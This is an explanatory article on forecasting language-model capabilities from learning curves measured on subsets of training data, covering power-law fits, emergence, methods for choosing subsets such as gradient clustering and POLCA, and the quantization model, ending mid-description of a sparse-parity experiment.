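# Forecasting a model's behaviour from learning curves on subsets of its data

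## What a learning curve on a subset of data is

A learning curve plots a machine-learning model's performance against the amount of some resource used in its training, such as the number of examples or the size of the model. For a large language model, a program that predicts text one piece at a time, the usual curve tracks the average error over a huge mixture of text. That curve is smooth, and developers use it to estimate how good a larger model will be before training it. Researchers can also measure the error on only part of the text, such as the computer code, the chemistry papers, the last digits of sums, or one word in one sentence. Each part has its own learning curve, which may have a very different shape from the smooth average.

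Forecasting from subset curves means measuring these separate curves on smaller models, extending each one to the scale of a model that hasn't been trained yet, and using the extended curves to predict what that model will be able to do. A subset here is a kind of data, from a whole domain down to a single token. In the literature, the word can also mean a smaller random sample of the same data. For example, *Predicting accuracy on large datasets from smaller pilot data* (Johnson, Anderson and colleagues, 2018) extrapolates a classifier's accuracy from subsets of a pilot dataset.

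### Loss, scale and the floor

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss on each token in the text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0 nats, 0.5 gives 0.69, 0.1 gives 2.3, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The average loss over many tokens is the cross-entropy loss.

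Scale is the quantity on the horizontal axis, commonly training steps, amount of data, model size or total compute. A training step is one update to the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Data is measured in tokens, model size usually in parameters, and total compute in arithmetic operations over the whole run. In a single pass through the data, the number of tokens equals the number of steps times the number of tokens per step, and compute grows roughly with tokens times parameters. Although these quantities are related, the loss falls at a different rate with each, so a learning curve is hard to interpret unless its horizontal axis is labelled.

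Over a wide range of scales the loss often follows a power law with a floor:

L(x) = E + A x^(-a)

Here x is the scale and E is the floor, the loss that remains however large the scale gets. The amplitude A is the gap between the loss and the floor at x = 1, and the exponent a sets how fast that gap closes. A language model's loss has a floor because text is partly unpredictable; when several next words are reasonable, nobody can know for certain which one the writer picked.

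If E = 1.5, A = 2 and a = 0.25, with x in billions of tokens, the loss is 3.5 nats at 1 billion tokens, 2.5 at 16 billion, 2.0 at 256 billion and 1.75 at 4,096 billion. Every sixteenfold increase in data halves the gap to the floor, E. The formula has three unknowns, so the first three measurements are enough to solve for them and forecast the fourth. Noise in real measurements makes this harder. Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues fitted the same formula to the error rates of image classifiers in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020). Their curves were accurate, but their estimate of the floor varied widely when they resampled the data points.

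### Earlier extrapolations

In 1993 Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Curves*, used this form to save training time at AT&T Bell Laboratories. They had 60,000 images of handwritten digits and a new network that would need three weeks to train on all of them. Their method combined the error on fresh images, which starts above the floor and falls towards it, with the error on the training images, which starts below the floor and rises towards it. If both approach the floor at the same rate, their sum is 2E at every scale and their difference is 2A x^(-a), which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The two lines together give E, A and a. From runs on at most 12,000 images, they predicted that the new network's error on the full set would be less than half that of the old one. They then trained it on the full set, and the measured error agreed well with the prediction.

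In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) extended the idea to translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They cut each training set into random samples that roughly doubled in size, over two to three orders of magnitude, and searched for the best model at every size. Power laws fitted the results in all four fields, with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35, whereas theory had mostly predicted 0.5 or 1. They also described three parts of a learning curve: with very little data the model does no better than guessing, then the error falls as a power law, and finally it levels off at a floor.

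In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted power laws to the loss of language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The exponent was about 0.076 for model size, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the number of parameters therefore cut the loss by only about 5%. These fits let the loss fall towards zero, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that it must flatten out somewhere above zero.

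The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a subset forecast in its simplest form. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on its internal codebase, which was not part of the training data. It fitted a power law in compute, plus a constant for the loss floor, to models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. The prediction, made shortly after the run began and without looking at partial results, proved accurate. Most tests of forecasting methods are backtests, which are weaker because the researcher forecasts from smaller models and then scores the forecast on larger models that already exist.

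### Checkpoints and completed runs

The points of a learning curve can come from checkpoints (copies of the model) saved during a single training run, or from separate completed runs with different amounts of data or different model sizes. The two kinds of plot look alike but measure different things. In *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, Mohr and van Rijn (2022) distinguish iteration curves, which show how a learner's performance changes as it goes over a fixed set of examples repeatedly, from observation curves, which show how performance changes with additional examples. Hestness and colleagues used the term "learning curve" only for completed runs.

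For language models the contrast is weaker, because developers usually make about one pass through the data, so a later checkpoint has also seen more text. A checkpoint still differs from a finished run on the same amount of text because of the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Under the common cosine schedule, the learning rate declines smoothly over the planned length of the run, so updates are still fairly large halfway through a long run. A run planned to end at that point would have finished the decline and usually reached a lower loss. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) therefore warns that checkpoints from cosine runs bias a fit. Its runs hold the learning rate constant and reduce it to zero only over the final 20% of tokens, so that a longer run can continue from a checkpoint of a shorter one.

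It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, accept that a partly trained model generally differs from a model fully trained on less data, and that no theory predicts how. But across 485 models, they found that adding checkpoints to the fit substantially improved forecasts of the final loss. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey that redid such fits on a smaller set of models, found that checkpoints sometimes made the results more stable, depending on other choices in the fitting. Checkpoints take little extra compute, so it is reasonable to use them, but anyone who does should record which points are checkpoints and which schedule produced them.

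### Two curves for the same subset

Suppose a developer trains a model on 16 billion tokens, 9% of them computer code. The data mix, meaning the share of the training data that comes from each subset, is 9% code and 91% everything else. If the developer scales the run to 256 billion tokens with the same mix, the code grows from 1.4 to 23 billion tokens and the rest from about 15 to 233 billion. A plot of the loss on code against the total number of training tokens is called a whole-run curve.

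The developer could instead hold the rest at 15 billion tokens and raise only the code to 23 billion. Plotting the loss on code against the amount of code then gives an own-data curve, the kind that Tae and Whang (2020) estimate in *Slice Tuner* to decide which data to buy. Both curves end at the same amount of code, but there is no reason to expect the same loss there. The model at the end of the whole-run curve has also trained on sixteen times as much other text, some of which may help it with code, and code makes up 61% of the mix at the end of the own-data curve.

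A subset can have a whole-run curve without any training data of its own. Kaplan and colleagues trained only on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, but the loss also fell smoothly with model size on books, Wikipedia and a general web crawl. GPT-4's loss on the internal codebase is another example. A forecast for the next, larger model normally needs whole-run curves, since everything grows at once. Own-data curves are useful when the developer plans to change the mix of training data.

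### The aggregate curve as a weighted sum

The aggregate curve is the learning curve of the average loss over all the data. If the subsets cover the data without overlapping, it equals the sum of the subset curves, each multiplied by its share w of the tokens:

L(x) = w₁L₁(x) + w₂L₂(x) + …

This is arithmetic, so it holds exactly at every scale. The shares come from the text on which the researcher measures the loss, and they match the data mix only if that text is a fair sample of the training data.

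The numbers below are invented. The prose row repeats the earlier power law with a floor, and the last subset is the digits in the answers to addition problems.

| Loss in nats | Share | 1 billion tokens | 16 billion | 256 billion | 4,096 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 90% | 3.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| Code | 9% | 3.50 | 1.25 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Digits of sums | 1% | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0.30 |
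| Aggregate | 100% | 3.49 | 2.39 | 1.88 | 1.63 |

The aggregate loss falls smoothly, even though the model learns to add between the last two columns. Its loss on a digit drops from 2.30, the result of guessing among ten digits, to 0.30, which corresponds to a probability of 74% on the right one. Had the model learned nothing about addition, the aggregate loss in the last column would be 1.65 instead of 1.63. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varies by about 0.02 nats between runs that differ only in random seed, so a change of that size would be indistinguishable from this variation.

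Real training runs show the same thing at the level of single tokens. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and recorded its loss on each token of a fixed validation text at successive checkpoints. The average loss followed a power law after an early transient, but the loss on a typical token stayed on a high plateau, dropped over a short stretch of training and settled on a lower plateau. The learning time τ of a token or subset is the scale at which its loss falls fastest, here the middle of the drop. The same token dropped at about the same point in repeated runs with other random seeds. Many tokens had early learning times and progressively fewer had later ones, and this distribution was enough to reconstruct the slope of the average curve.

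Wang and colleagues got the same result from completed runs, 50 with different amounts of data and 60 with different model sizes. The result fits the quantization model, a theory in which knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, or quanta, that a model either has or lacks. But they allowed for tokens whose loss rises, and their S-shaped fits summarize noisy data. The fits also use the whole course of training, so they explain an average after the fact. They do not show that anyone could have predicted, while a token's loss was still on its upper plateau, when it would drop.

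How much learning curves differ between subsets depends on how finely the data is divided. Kaplan and colleagues measured nearly parallel curves on books, Wikipedia and web text, with almost the same exponent. But the curve for a whole domain is also an average, and it can hide as much variation as the curve for the full dataset does.

A forecaster can also check the extended subset curves by comparing their weighted sum with the extended aggregate curve, which should be close to it. The two will rarely agree exactly, because a sum of power laws with different exponents is not itself a power law, but a wide gap means that at least one of the extensions is wrong.

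### Predictable averages and unpredictable abilities

The mismatch between the average and its parts became a safety concern when developers began to spend heavily on larger models. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argues that a large model's loss on a broad mixture of text was predictable enough to justify the investment, but nobody could say in advance which abilities the model would gain. Its best-known example is OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020). Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion version reached 8% and the 175-billion version 80%. On a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing scores 25%, DeepMind's Gopher stayed under 30% at every size below 6 billion parameters and scored 60% at 280 billion.

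Researchers call it emergence when a model performs near chance up to some scale and then improves sharply, though they dispute how much of the sharpness comes from the way they score the answers. Ganguli and colleagues gave an explanation similar to the one in the table above. They argued that any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts, and that performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes slowly. They compared this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a given day than for a season.

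Two years later Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, called the combination a source of risk. They argued that reliable average gains make it easy to keep scaling, while uncertainty about particular abilities makes it hard to know what dangers the next model will bring. They asked for better scaling laws for individual tasks and suggested that forecasters use extra information, including performance on single examples. Subset curves are one way to use such information.

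### The steps of a forecast

A complete forecast has seven steps, and each one needs an assumption.

1. Divide the data into subsets. This assumes that the tokens within a subset improve together, so that one curve describes them all.
2. Decide which shapes a subset's curve may take, such as a power law with a floor or a sudden drop. The assumption is that larger models will not produce shapes that smaller ones never showed.
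3. Measure the loss on every subset at several smaller scales, fit a curve to each and extend it. The larger model must share its training recipe with the smaller ones, and the trend must not break on the way.
4. Turn each projected loss into a behaviour, for example the fraction of sums that the model gets right. The relation between the two has to hold at losses that no model has reached yet.
5. Look for capabilities that have not appeared. Some sign must exist beforehand, either in the loss or inside the model.
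6. Correct the curves if the larger model will have a different data mix. This assumes that the effects of changing the mix in small runs carry over to large ones.
7. Check the forecast against larger models, in a backtest or by waiting. The models available for the check must resemble the model that the forecast is about.

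## Choosing the subsets

The choice of subsets limits the forecast. A broad subset can hide different trends within it, just as the aggregate curve does. In a very small subset, random differences between training runs can hide the trend. The forecaster also needs a rule for assigning new text to subsets, because a list of particular tokens can't be used to sort the next document.

Some rules for choosing subsets use information available before training, such as where a document came from or how often a fact appears. Others group examples by how a model's loss, accuracy or gradients behaved on them during training. Grouping by training results can reveal skills that nobody thought to list, but it also makes it easy to mistake noise for a pattern.

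### Labels and metadata

Developers usually know the source of their training text, so the domain is the easiest label to use. For their 1.5-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues averaged the learning times of the validation tokens in each domain. The model learned books, papers and general web text earliest, then mathematics and factual material, then question answering and explicit reasoning, and finally code. The drops in loss hardly differed between domains. The median size in each was within 5% of the overall median, and the average shape was almost identical. A domain label therefore gives some information about when a model will learn a token, but little about how the loss will fall once it starts.

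A domain average still mixes tokens of very different difficulty. Much of a program consists of brackets and repeated variable names that a small model can predict, while the name of a function in an obscure library may need a very large one. Skills also cut across domains. Addition appears in textbooks, invoices, sports reports and code comments, so no domain curve isolates it. Someone has to think of addition and write a rule to find it, which means labels work least well for capabilities that nobody expects.

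Data is also easy to split by language, but the resulting curves are harder to compare. Wang and colleagues found slightly later learning times for Chinese tokens than for English ones, and suggested that the cause might be how the tokenizer splits Chinese, the balance of the corpus, or the rarity of some Chinese patterns. Tokenizers split some languages into shorter pieces than others, so two languages with the same loss per token can have different losses per sentence. Loss per character is a fairer comparison between languages that share a script.

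*Deconstructing Distributions* (Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) points out that two classifiers with the same overall accuracy can differ greatly on particular groups, which is a reason to divide data by population group. Doing so requires information about the people who wrote the text or appear in the picture, and most datasets lack it. Slice Tuner starts from subsets the developer has already defined.

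Splitting the data by a label can also make little difference to a forecast. Kaplun and colleagues compared image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on a newer test set built to resemble it. Accuracy on the dog photographs closely followed overall accuracy, so a separate forecast for dogs would add little to a forecast for the whole.

### How often a fact or skill occurs

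Frequency is a natural way to divide facts, because a fact usually has to appear in training several times before a model can recall it. The researcher needs access to the training data and something to count. To sort questions about birthplaces, for instance, one can count the documents that name both the person and the town. These counts grow in proportion to the training data, so a fact that appears once per billion tokens appears 16 times in a run on 16 billion tokens and 256 times in a run on 256 billion. If the smaller models know most facts that appeared a hundred times in their training data and few that appeared ten times, the researcher can list the facts that the larger model should learn.

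Two studies support the link between frequency and learning time. Wang and colleagues sorted tokens into bins by their frequency in the corpus and found that average learning time fell clearly from the rarest bin to the most common, with some local fluctuation. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran a more controlled test in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, the paper that proposed the quantization theory. They trained a small network on 500 puzzles at once, each asking whether the number of 1s among three particular bits, out of 100, was odd or even. Some puzzles appeared far more often than others, and the network learned them roughly in order of frequency. In the measured relation, a puzzle ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long to learn, less than the ten times expected if training time were inversely proportional to frequency.

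Examples of a skill are harder to count than examples of a fact. A search can't find every passage where the ability to add helps predict the next word, because some of those passages may not look like sums. Michaud and colleagues suggested that one could forecast a capability from how often it helps prediction, if one could estimate that frequency.

Frequency only partly determines when a model learns a token. Wang and colleagues measured how much preceding text a model needs to predict each token nearly as well as it does with the full context. Tokens that needed more text were learned later, and the trend continued past 256 tokens of context. Some skills may also depend on others, so a model might not learn a common skill until it has learned a rarer one. Michaud and colleagues listed this as a weakness of their theory, which treats pieces of knowledge as independent.

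### Difficulty

Another approach is to ignore what an example contains and look at which models get it right. Kaplun and colleagues did this for image classifiers. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, ten times on ImageNet and saved at least 30 checkpoints from each run. For every photograph, they plotted the share of networks that classified it correctly against the accuracy of those networks on the whole test set. This curve is the photograph's accuracy profile. They varied training time but plotted against overall accuracy so that they could compare networks that learn at different speeds.

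They sorted the photographs into four types. Even weak networks get the easy ones right, and even the strongest get the hard ones wrong. On compatible photographs, the chance of a correct answer roughly equals the network's overall accuracy. On non-monotone ones, it falls over some range as overall accuracy rises. To assign a type, they added up all the falls in a profile and called it non-monotone if the total exceeded 10 percentage points. They compared every other profile with a flat line at 100%, a flat line at 0% and the diagonal, and gave it the type of the closest one. A profile that rose from 20% to 60%, fell to 45% and then rose to 80% would count as non-monotone because it falls by 15 points.

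The non-monotone type matters for forecasting because an upward trend in smaller models may not continue in larger ones. One photograph showed corn cobs that could be mistaken for a honeycomb at low resolution. Weak networks classified them as a honeycomb, while somewhat better networks could rule that out but were not yet confident that they were corn. In other cases the label was wrong or ambiguous, so a better network scored worse because it recognised more of what was in the picture.

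A picture's profile depends on the training method as well as the picture. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, Kaplun and colleagues compared networks trained from scratch with networks pretrained on ImageNet. Pretraining removed almost all the non-monotone profiles and made most pictures compatible, while switching to a different architecture changed little. A forecaster should therefore take profiles from models trained the same way as the target.

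The method also takes a lot of compute. The CIFAR-10 profiles came from 50 runs for each kind of network, which is feasible for small image classifiers but not for large language models. And a profile that is flat at zero can't be used to predict when it will rise, even though a larger model's new abilities would show up on the hard examples.

### Clustering tokens by their gradients

Two automatic methods search a model's internals for signs that different tokens depend on the same skill. Quanta Discovery from Gradients, by Michaud and colleagues, uses the gradient of the loss on each token. The gradient has one number per parameter, showing how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. If a model predicts two tokens with the same mechanism, the same parameters should matter for both, so their gradients should point in similar directions.

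The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose the tokens. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 from the test portion of The Pile, a public collection of text. They kept only tokens with a loss below 0.1 nats, meaning that the model gave the correct token a probability above 90%. They left out tokens that the model could have copied from a repeated phrase earlier in the passage, because these were very common and the method clustered them badly.
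2. Compute the gradient for each token. The model was the smallest in Pythia, a family of open language models, with about 19 million parameters outside its embedding layers.
3. Scale every gradient to the same length and measure the angle between each pair. The similarity is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0.5 for gradients at right angles and 0 for opposite ones.
4. Apply spectral clustering, an algorithm that treats the similarities as links in a network and cuts the network where the links are weak. The researcher sets the number of clusters, and the published examples come from a run with 400.

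Many of the clusters made sense, but not all. One contained numbers that continued a sequence. These are different tokens, but predicting them takes the same skill. Most clusters contained a single repeated token, usually for a consistent reason. For a model trained on simple children's stories, one cluster contained the comma that follows an opening phrase such as "One day".

Michaud and colleagues also used the clusters to test their theory, which predicts that some skills are much more common than others. On a logarithmic plot of cluster size against rank, the points should fall on a line with a slope of about -1.08, a figure derived from how quickly the Pythia models' loss falls as the models get larger. The measured slope was about -1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000. This makes the 100th cluster 17 times as large as the 1,000th, compared with 12 times at the predicted slope.

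They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the measured slope of -1.24 is compatible with the prediction, but the test is weak. It's unclear how many clusters to ask for, so they drew a curve for each of many choices and measured the slope of the outer edge of all the curves together. They also ran the method on the network trained on 500 puzzles, where they had set the frequencies themselves and the true slope was -1.4, and got about -1.1. If the method flattened the slope by as much on real text, the true slope there would be steeper than -1.24 and further from the prediction.

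The main limitation for forecasting is that the first step selects only tokens that the model already predicts well, so the method can list the skills that a small model has but not the ones that a larger model will gain. The method also puts each token in exactly one cluster, which assumes that each prediction is monogenic, meaning that it depends on a single quantum. Michaud and colleagues called that assumption probably unrealistic.

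### Splitting the loss along directions in the model

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method for tokens that depend on several skills. Training moves a model through a space with one dimension per parameter. POLCA picks a few directions in that space and estimates how much of the change in each token's loss came from movement along each direction.

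1. Choose the directions. At regular checkpoints, find the direction in which the average loss curves most sharply, ignoring directions already on the list. Such directions are eigenvectors of the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives.
2. Split the loss. For each token, direction and pair of neighbouring checkpoints, multiply the slope of the loss along the direction by the distance moved, then add half the curvature times the distance squared. With a slope of -2, a curvature of 4 and a movement of 0.1, the change is -0.2 + 0.02 = -0.18. The running total over training is the token's projected loss along that direction.
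3. Discard directions along which the average projected loss rises over the run. For each remaining direction, also discard the tokens whose own projected loss rises.
4. Cluster the remaining curves, separately for each direction, by their shape and timing. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, leaves unusual curves out of every cluster.

Because the last step treats each direction separately, one token can belong to several clusters.

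Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on a 9-million-parameter model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Each answer had four digits. The model had to learn to add the right pair of digits for each position and to carry a 1 when needed, which are two kinds of skill. In 478 + 256 = 0734, the tens digit is 3 because 7 + 5 is 12 and the units carry 1. The validation set had 1,250 sums, or 5,000 answer digits.

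Clustering the plain loss curves largely recovered the four digit positions, whose losses fall at different times, but it didn't recover carrying. With POLCA, the clusters along the first direction matched digit position, and one cluster along the second consisted mostly of digits that receive a carry. The table compares the methods by their purest carrying cluster and by their share of clusters with a late breakthrough. A breakthrough is late if the cluster's curves accelerate most, on average, after step 1,000, when the average loss has already levelled off.

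| Curves clustered | Carries in the purest cluster | Clusters with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 51% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual parameter | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA with high-curvature directions | 97% | 36% |

If the numbers in the sums are random, a carry reaches 45% of the tens digits and 49.5% of the hundreds digits, so the 51% for plain loss is about what chance would give. High-curvature directions reached 97%, but random directions reached 90%. Much of the gain may therefore come from splitting the loss at all, or from having up to 50 directions in which to look for the purest cluster. High-curvature directions made a larger difference to the late breakthroughs, but that measure is generous because every curve has a point of greatest acceleration, even one that is only noise.

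The English test used a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with 12,600 validation tokens and 30 directions. Kangaslahti and colleagues dropped four directions because the average loss rose along them. They could describe at least one cluster in 22 of the remaining 26 with one or two parts of speech. One cluster held the words "to" and "from" after the opening clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss on phrases that rename a noun moved opposite to the loss on similar phrases in lists. Clustering the plain loss curves found only a simpler skill, finishing a noun that spans several tokens. The researchers refined the automatic labels by hand after reading the examples nearest each cluster's centre, so the labels involve some judgement.

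It is unclear whether these clusters help with forecasting. The directions are specific to one model's parameters, and a larger model has different parameters, so a forecaster cannot extend a projected-loss curve from one model size to the next. The grouping might transfer as a rule such as "digits that receive a carry", but the forecaster would then have to measure the plain loss on those digits, and they do not stand out in the plain loss. Computing the directions also takes a lot of compute, and the method needs frequent checkpoints. Kangaslahti and colleagues have used it only on small models.

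### Grouping questions by how predictably they scale

If the aim is to predict a benchmark score, the examples to group are the benchmark's questions. In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, Xu, Chen and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) grouped questions by how smaller models' success on them changes with model size. They trained nine models with 122 million to 70 billion parameters on the same mixture of data and tried to predict the largest model's scores from the other eight.

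For each question, they sampled 100 answers from every smaller model and recorded the pass rate, the share of correct answers. To reduce noise, they averaged the rates over three neighbouring checkpoints. A question's pass rates, listed from the smallest model to the largest, show how performance on it changes with model size. A question with rates of 0, 5, 20 and 50% belongs with others that start low and climb, and one with rates of 60, 75, 85 and 90% belongs with others that are nearly solved. Their clustering algorithm limits how far a question can be from the centre of its cluster and requires at least 10 questions in each cluster.

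They then fitted a curve of accuracy against compute to each cluster and kept only clusters whose curves rose clearly towards a reasonably high ceiling. The questions in those clusters form the predictable subset. To forecast the score on this subset, they extended the curves and averaged them, weighted by cluster size. They converted the result into a score for the whole benchmark using a smooth curve fitted to the scores of models evaluated on both. This assumes that the unpredictable questions are similar in type to the predictable ones, so that the two scores rise and fall together.

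Grouping questions by difficulty helps because accuracy depends on the spread of the losses as well as their average. If a model has a loss of 0 nats on one question and 4 on another, its chance of a correct answer is 100% on the first and 2% on the second, or 51% on average. If it has a loss of 2 nats on both, the average loss is the same, but the chance of a correct answer is only 14% on each. A single curve for a mixed benchmark doesn't distinguish these cases. Loss predicts accuracy more reliably when the questions are of similar difficulty.

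Across eight benchmarks, the average error for the 70-billion-parameter model was 1.55 percentage points, and the largest was 2.68. The best method without the grouping had an average error of 3.10. However, besides the small models, Xu and colleagues used the scores of Qwen2-72B, an open model about as large as the target, to fix the final conversion. Using Qwen2-72B's scores as the forecast would have given an average error of 2.6 points, so the grouping accounts for less of the accuracy than one would infer from the 1.55 average. A version without the conversion step, and so without Qwen2-72B, had an average error of 2.24.

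The method also leaves out the questions of most interest for studying new capabilities. If every small model failed a question on every attempt, Xu and colleagues removed it before clustering, because the data give no way to tell when larger models would start to solve it. On BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, a third of the questions fell in no cluster, and the predictable subset covered only about half. The forecast may still give the right total for BBH, but it cannot identify which questions outside that subset the larger model will solve.

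### Fine subsets and noisy curves

All these methods require choosing how finely to divide the data. Suppose that 100 tokens depend on one skill, that their loss falls by 0.5 nats when a model acquires it, and that each token's loss varies randomly by about 0.3 nats between training runs. Averaging over n tokens reduces this variation to 0.3/√n, which is 0.03 nats for all 100 tokens, so the drop is about 17 times larger than the noise.

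If the forecaster can't pick out those tokens, and they sit in a subset of 10,000, the subset's average loss falls by only 0.005 nats, which is less than twice the noise of 0.003. The ratio is no better if the forecaster looks at each token separately, because it then compares a drop of 0.5 with noise of 0.3. The best subset contains all the tokens that share the skill and no others, since adding unrelated tokens or splitting the group makes the skill harder to see.

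Real subsets are noisier than this calculation implies. Tokens from the same document tend to vary together, so 100 of them carry less information than 100 from separate documents. Some variation, like the 0.02 nats that Kaplan and colleagues found between runs with different seeds, affects all tokens at once, so a larger subset does not average it away. The 400 gradient clusters averaged 25 tokens each, which is enough for a person to recognise a skill but very few for a learning curve. A sensible way to use such a cluster is to write a rule for what its tokens have in common, then collect thousands of new tokens that fit the rule.

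Xu and colleagues compared clustering algorithms and found that those that allowed loose clusters had larger average errors, of 2.5 points or more. But the algorithm that produced the tightest clusters wasn't the best either, with an average error of 2.8 points. Xu and colleagues attributed this to having to fix the number of clusters in advance, which made the algorithm's results unstable on some benchmarks.

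### Choosing a subset because its loss dropped

A researcher who searches for tokens whose loss falls suddenly will find some, even if the model has learned nothing suddenly. Picking a subset because its loss dropped and then citing that drop as evidence of a breakthrough is a selection error.

Choosing tokens by how much they improve can make random variation look like a large gain. Suppose a larger model is no better than a smaller one on 10 million tokens, and each model's loss per token varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats. The 1,000 tokens with the biggest apparent improvement will show an average drop in loss of about 1.7 nats, which would look like a new skill on a plot. If the researcher trained both models again with new random seeds, the same 1,000 tokens would show no drop on average.

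Michaud and colleagues recorded the losses of the Pythia models on about 10 million tokens and displayed some of the most abrupt and some of the smoothest curves. They noted that the abrupt curves might be noise, and that several runs with different seeds at each model size would help settle the question. The repeated runs by Wang and colleagues are good evidence that some sudden drops are real, but they don't show how common such drops are, because the paper displays only chosen examples. POLCA has a milder selection problem. It discards every token whose projected loss rises, nearly half of them for a typical direction in the arithmetic test, so a falling curve in the remaining clusters isn't evidence of learning. The match between a cluster and a skill such as carrying is better evidence, because the clustering didn't use the skill labels.

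To avoid picking subsets for their noise, a researcher can choose them using some training runs and measure them on others. For example, they could train four runs at each scale, pick the subsets using two, and plot the learning curves from the other two. The runs need different starting parameters and a different order of data. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run can't replace separate runs, because they share almost all of their training. Reporting how many subsets were searched also helps readers judge the results, because a test with a 5% false positive rate would flag about 20 of 400 subsets by chance even if none had a real effect.

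Kaplun and colleagues did something close to this with CIFAR-10-Neg, a set of 1,000 pictures on which better classifiers do worse. They trained several ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, ran them on a separate collection with the same ten classes, and took from each class the 100 pictures with the most strongly non-monotone profiles. This selection guaranteed that ResNet-18 would get worse on these pictures as it improved elsewhere, so its results there are not evidence of the effect. They then tested DenseNet-121, an architecture they had not used in the selection, and found the same pattern. As accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 80%, accuracy on the selected pictures fell by about 20 points.

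In the same construction, the selection does determine one result. To avoid mislabelled pictures, Kaplun and colleagues kept only those that CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, classified correctly after further training on CIFAR-10. CLIP scores 100% on the set by design, as they point out, so the score doesn't measure its ability.

In forecasting, the same mistake can also happen when the target model influences the choice of subsets. Xu and colleagues intended to keep the 70-billion-parameter target out of the clustering, but their appendix describes nine pass rates per question, and only eight of their models were smaller than the target, so it is unclear whether they fully succeeded. They also compared clustering algorithms by their forecast error on the target, and the 1.55 points they report is the lowest of those errors. A stricter test would choose the algorithm and its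 settings using one target, then use them to forecast a second model that was not used to choose them.

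## What shape a subset's curve takes

To extend a subset's curve, a forecaster has to assume a shape for it. The usual choice is the power law with a floor, which suits averages over large amounts of text. Single tokens often behave differently, and a subset's size is somewhere between one token and the whole dataset. Researchers disagree about whether models learn in small jumps or gradually, and measurements on language models haven't settled the question.

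### The quantization model

Michaud and colleagues derived the power law from three hypotheses.

1. Predicting text takes a very large number of separate quanta, and a model's loss depends only on which ones it has.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, so they have a natural order. A well-trained model learns them in that order, and a larger one gets further down the list.
3. The frequencies with which text uses the quanta follow a power law.

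Under these hypotheses, the share of tokens that use the quantum at position k is

p_k = k^(-(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive number and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. If α = 0.4, text uses the first quantum 25 times as often as the tenth.

The derivation assumes that every token is monogenic, so that it relies on one quantum only. The loss on a token is B if the model lacks the quantum and E if it has it, with the same B and E for all quanta. A model with the first n quanta therefore has an average loss of

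L_n = E + (B − E)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

Replacing the sum with an integral from n to infinity gives

L_n ≈ E + A n^(-α), with A = (B − E) / (α ζ(α+1))

This is the power law with a floor, where the scale is the number of quanta. Each new quantum causes a jump, but the jumps are so small and numerous that the average looks smooth.

A developer doesn't control n directly, so the theory also needs an assumption about how parameters and data limit it. If each quantum takes up C parameters, a model with N parameters has room for N/C quanta, and the excess loss (the part above the floor) is proportional to N^(-α). If a model needs m examples of a quantum to learn it, D training examples are enough to learn every quantum with D p_k ≥ m. The last of these is at position n ∝ (D/m)^(1/(α+1)), so the excess loss is proportional to D^(-α/(α+1)). Michaud and colleagues got the same exponent for training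 steps by assuming that the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

With α = 0.4, ten times the parameters gives ten times the quanta and divides the excess loss by 2.5. Ten times the data gives only 5.2 times the quanta and divides the excess loss by 1.9, because each new quantum is rarer than the last.

The result doesn't depend much on B being the same for all quanta. Michaud and colleagues also let B be larger for rarer quanta, as it would be for a model that guesses each token from its overall frequency. This adds to the curve a logarithmic term that matters less as n grows.

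In the theory, the shape of a subset's loss curve depends on where its quanta are on the list. The loss falls gradually if they are spread widely, and suddenly if the subset depends on one quantum or on several close together.

### The 500-puzzle experiment

Michaud and colleagues designed their 500-puzzle task, multitask sparse parity, so that the hypotheses would hold. Each input has 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on to select the puzzle, followed by the 100 bits that the puzzles use. The puzzle frequencies follow the power law with α = 0.4. In a batch of 20,000 examples, the most common puzzle appears about 6,900 times and the rarest about once.

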